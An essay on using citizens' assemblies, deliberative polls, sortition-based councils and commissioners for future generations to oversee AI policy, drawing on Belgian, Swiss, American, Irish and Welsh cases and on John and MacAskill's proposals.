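In 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, asked a panel of citizens how AI should develop in Europe. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes a procedure that most citizens' assemblies follow in some form.

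1. Invitation. The organisers wrote to 16,200 randomly selected people and sent half the letters to those in less favourable circumstances, who tend not to volunteer. They received 1,170 replies from people willing to take part.
2. Stratified draw. From these volunteers they drew 60 people, balanced by age, sex, region, language and social background. They excluded politicians, party employees and serving diplomats, but not people who worked for AI companies.
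3. Briefing. Members tried out 15 uses of AI and put questions to experts.
4. Deliberation. Over three weekends they worked mostly in small groups, with professional facilitators. Each member received €320.
5. Recommendation. They voted on nine messages, which the organisers passed to the Belgian government and the EU.

A stratified draw gives volunteers unequal chances. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers have degrees, but the organisers want a panel of 20 with only six graduates. Each graduate has a 10% chance of a seat, and everyone else has a 35% chance.

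This can correct for education but not for everything that affects who volunteers, such as a dislike of meetings. The organisers of a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 wrote to 7,000 people and found only 177 willing and able to attend for four days. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), graduates made up 49% of those volunteers but 38% of the 40 people chosen.

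Overseers chosen by lot are arguably hard to capture because they don't need campaign money or a party's support, and a company can't spend years befriending them when nobody knows in advance who they will be. Most will return to their old jobs afterwards, so few can hope for a career in the industry. But a company can easily find out who writes the questions, chooses the speakers and runs the meetings, and try to influence them instead.

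### What panels on AI have recommended

The Belgian panel wanted AI that helps workers without replacing them, more teaching about AI, and human involvement in its use. Its members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the briefings may have been too favourable.

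Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are suspicious of the briefings the panel received. They attended all three weekends and found that most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. Before the last weekend, the organisers changed their choice of speakers because they thought members had become too critical of AI. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly lent support to policies that big technology companies had already shaped.

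The change of speakers is serious evidence of steering the panel, but its members didn't simply repeat the industry's views. They warned that a few companies had too much power and suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining. A statement published by Press Club Brussels also acknowledged a gap between the panel's concerns and the EU's AI Act, particularly over deepfakes and the environment.

The panel had little chance to close that gap, because EU negotiators had agreed on the Act two months before the panel first met. Belgium's foreign ministry promised that the panel's work would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government. But the organisers had asked for a broad vision instead of specific recommendations, so it would be hard to show that anyone had ignored the panel's work.

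The Swiss assembly was more specific. Its 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Members also asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL, the university that had organised the assembly and supplied its main expert, as a possible recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality very highly, but there is no need to suspect manipulation, because a survey before the assembly had found that people trusted universities far more than technology companies. Even so, an organiser with a stake in the outcome should not also provide the main briefing.

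In that survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or impossible to control. The assembly's opening message called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of the 20 proposals would give anyone the authority to halt a dangerous model. Members chose their own priorities and had only four days, so they concentrated on schools, jobs, copyright and fraud. An assembly meant to advise on frontier AI would need a narrower question.

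Deliberative polls involve more people and measure changes in their opinions more carefully. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law that compared 202 Americans who had deliberated with 273 who had not. A control group can show whether deliberation changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was fair. Colorado has since replaced the law with a bill based on a working group's proposal, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The poll isn't known to have influenced the bill.

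A month later the same laboratory worked with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies to ask 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were wary of medical and financial uses but more open to them if a person had to approve the final action. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, a safeguard that any such body should copy. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) repeats these findings but doesn't commit the company to acting on them.

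Citizens' assemblies have had more influence when politicians agreed to put the result to a public vote. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to the 2018 referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban. An Irish parliamentary committee has also recommended an assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the committee was still asking the government for one in June 2026.

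### Giving a randomly chosen body power

Some campaigners want citizens chosen by lot to do more than give occasional advice. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI and society. The Sortition Foundation, a British campaign group, wants to replace the House of Lords with a House of Citizens chosen by lot. The political scientist Hélène Landemore would eventually let rotating groups of citizens replace elected politicians altogether.

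Existing bodies are much more modest. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and the Brussels region holds assemblies of 45 citizens and 15 members of its parliament. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) points out that such assemblies depend on political institutions for money and standing, and elected politicians usually decide whether to adopt their proposals.

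The proposed American council for choosing AI constitutions would have more influence, because its choices would affect who could win federal contracts. Its 100 members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. But according to Tech Policy Press, AI experts in government and industry would prepare the training materials, and the council would select three constitutions, not write them. Many of the candidate constitutions would come from AI companies. Members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to submit one.

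Such a council would settle questions of value, the part of the job that least requires technical expertise. Its members could reasonably decide whether a model should obey its user or refuse a harmful request. They would find it much harder to judge whether a constitution had changed a model's behaviour, and would rely on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to do that. An administration could therefore influence the council through the center without choosing any of the council's members.

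Short terms make this dependence worse. Members would start with little knowledge of AI and leave soon after becoming useful, while the staff who briefed them stayed on. Replacing half the council each year would keep some experience on it, but the staff would still know more than the members. The council would need its own budget and the right to hire advisers whom neither ministers nor companies had picked.

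Chance also matters if a small body makes binding decisions. Suppose 55% of the public would oppose releasing a model. A purely random draw of 40 people would produce a majority in favour about 21% of the time, and a draw of 100 would do so about 13% of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority to approve a release would nearly eliminate such results, but would also block some releases that most people wanted. A narrow majority does less damage when the body only advises, because politicians can see how close the vote was.

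### A house for future generations

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill want to combine selection by lot with a duty to people who don't yet exist. They argue that future people will probably far outnumber those alive today and matter just as much, yet have almost no political representation. In their view, politicians neglect future people because they know too little about the distant future, care more about their contemporaries, and need to win the next election, and each of these causes requires a different remedy.

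John and MacAskill's more cautious proposal is a futures assembly, a permanent body of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years, receive a salary like a legislator's and set their own agenda. Governments could reject their advice, but John and MacAskill expect that doing so would damage a government's reputation. The Belgian and Swiss panels are a reason to doubt this, because a government's reputation is unlikely to suffer when it ignores an assembly that few people have heard of.

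The bolder proposal is an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. A bill would have to pass both this house and a lower house that looks after people alive today. Most members of the upper house would be ordinary citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some drawn at random from lists of experts in different fields. Many of the AI experts on those lists would work for AI companies.

John and MacAskill would pay members partly through "backwards pensioning". The house and an independent research body would agree on measurable long-term goals, and decades later members' pensions would depend on how far the country had met them. Alternatively, the members serving at that later date would judge their predecessors. They would know that their own successors would judge them, so each generation of legislators would have a reason to think about the next.

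The idea works better for steady problems, such as public debt, than for rare disasters. Suppose a safety law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over 30 years from 1% to 0.5%, and members receive a pension of £20,000 a year if no catastrophe occurs and nothing if one does. Passing the law raises the expected pension from £19,800 to £19,900. An extra £100 a year is little reward for halving the danger, and a sufficiently bad catastrophe would leave nobody to pay pensions. Later legislators could reward good judgement instead of good luck, but they would struggle to tell the two apart if nothing had gone wrong.

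John and MacAskill call the house speculative and say it would need a much stronger culture of long-term thinking than any country has now. Like existing upper chambers, it also couldn't restrain companies that no law yet covers.

### Four bodies that spoke for the future

Existing bodies that speak for future people are mostly made up of commissioners or elected politicians, so they don't test selection by lot, though they do show how much power politicians will tolerate in such a body.

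| Body | Powers | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Demand information and ask for time to comment on bills | Advised on bills in most areas except defence and foreign affairs | Parliament appointed no new commissioner in 2006 and later abolished the post |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Investigate complaints, go to court and seek to suspend harmful official decisions | Opposed a straw-burning power station in the Tokaj wine region | Became a deputy in a larger office in 2012, with less independence |
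| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Review public bodies and make recommendations they must answer | Opposed a new stretch of the M4 motorway | Still operating |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Study long-term questions and respond to a government report each term | Held a hearing with the language model GPT-3 in 2021 | Permanent since 2000 |

The Israeli commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, had no veto. But when ministers wanted to pass a bill quickly, his request for time to study it could be almost as effective. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. Once Shoham's five-year term ended, they could stop the interference by not replacing him.

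Hungary's ombudsman, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had more direct legal powers. He lost his separate office when a new constitution took effect under Viktor Orbán's government. John and MacAskill take the Israeli and Hungarian cases as a sign that bodies with decisive powers are too partisan to survive a change of government. That is plausible, but two cases are thin evidence, and Hungary merged all its specialist ombudsmen into one office at the same time.

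Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner by law in 2015. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain why they won't. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, criticised the plan for an M4 relief road, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it even though a planning inspector had supported it. He cited the cost as well as the environment, so her criticism can't fully explain the decision. Her office could question a Welsh hospital's purchase of an AI system but had no authority over the company that built it.

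Finland's committee has lasted longest, probably because its 17 members are MPs. They don't threaten their colleagues' power, and politicians have little reason to close a committee they may want to sit on. But the committee rarely handles bills and could not stop a company from releasing a model.

### Who checks a claim made for people not yet born?

Unlike today's patients, people who will live in 2126 can't be asked whether they would accept a small risk of catastrophe in return for earlier cures. One commissioner could sincerely say that future people need AI developers to slow down, and another that every year of delay would deprive future people of medical progress. No future person could object to either claim, so a commissioner's own views about AI could decide what "future generations" appear to want.

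A body that speaks for future people is also easy to close, because they can't protest as farmers do when a government abolishes a farm subsidy. Living allies, such as parents and environmental groups, can defend it, but they will naturally defend the causes they already support. An AI commissioner who blocked a popular model would immediately make enemies among companies and users, while the people who benefited might not be born for decades.

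If the commissioner had to publish forecasts and assumptions, others could challenge at least some of the claims. Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue*, introduced a bill in the House of Lords that would have placed a similar duty on public bodies, requiring them to assess how their proposals would affect people at least 25 years ahead or explain why no assessment was necessary. The bill did not become law. No one can predict AI's effects over 25 years with much confidence, but under a similar rule ministers would have to put their assumptions in writing, and others could check those about the near term within a year or two.

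The power could also go to legislators who already have voters to defend them. *Institutions for Future Generations* describes a rule under which a set minority of a legislature could stall or veto a bill it judged to be in contempt of future generations, unless a court overturned the decision. For example, a third of MPs could suspend a bill that weakened safety tests for frontier models. An opposition party would be tempted to use the same rule against any bill it disliked, so the courts would have to decide which objections were really about the future.
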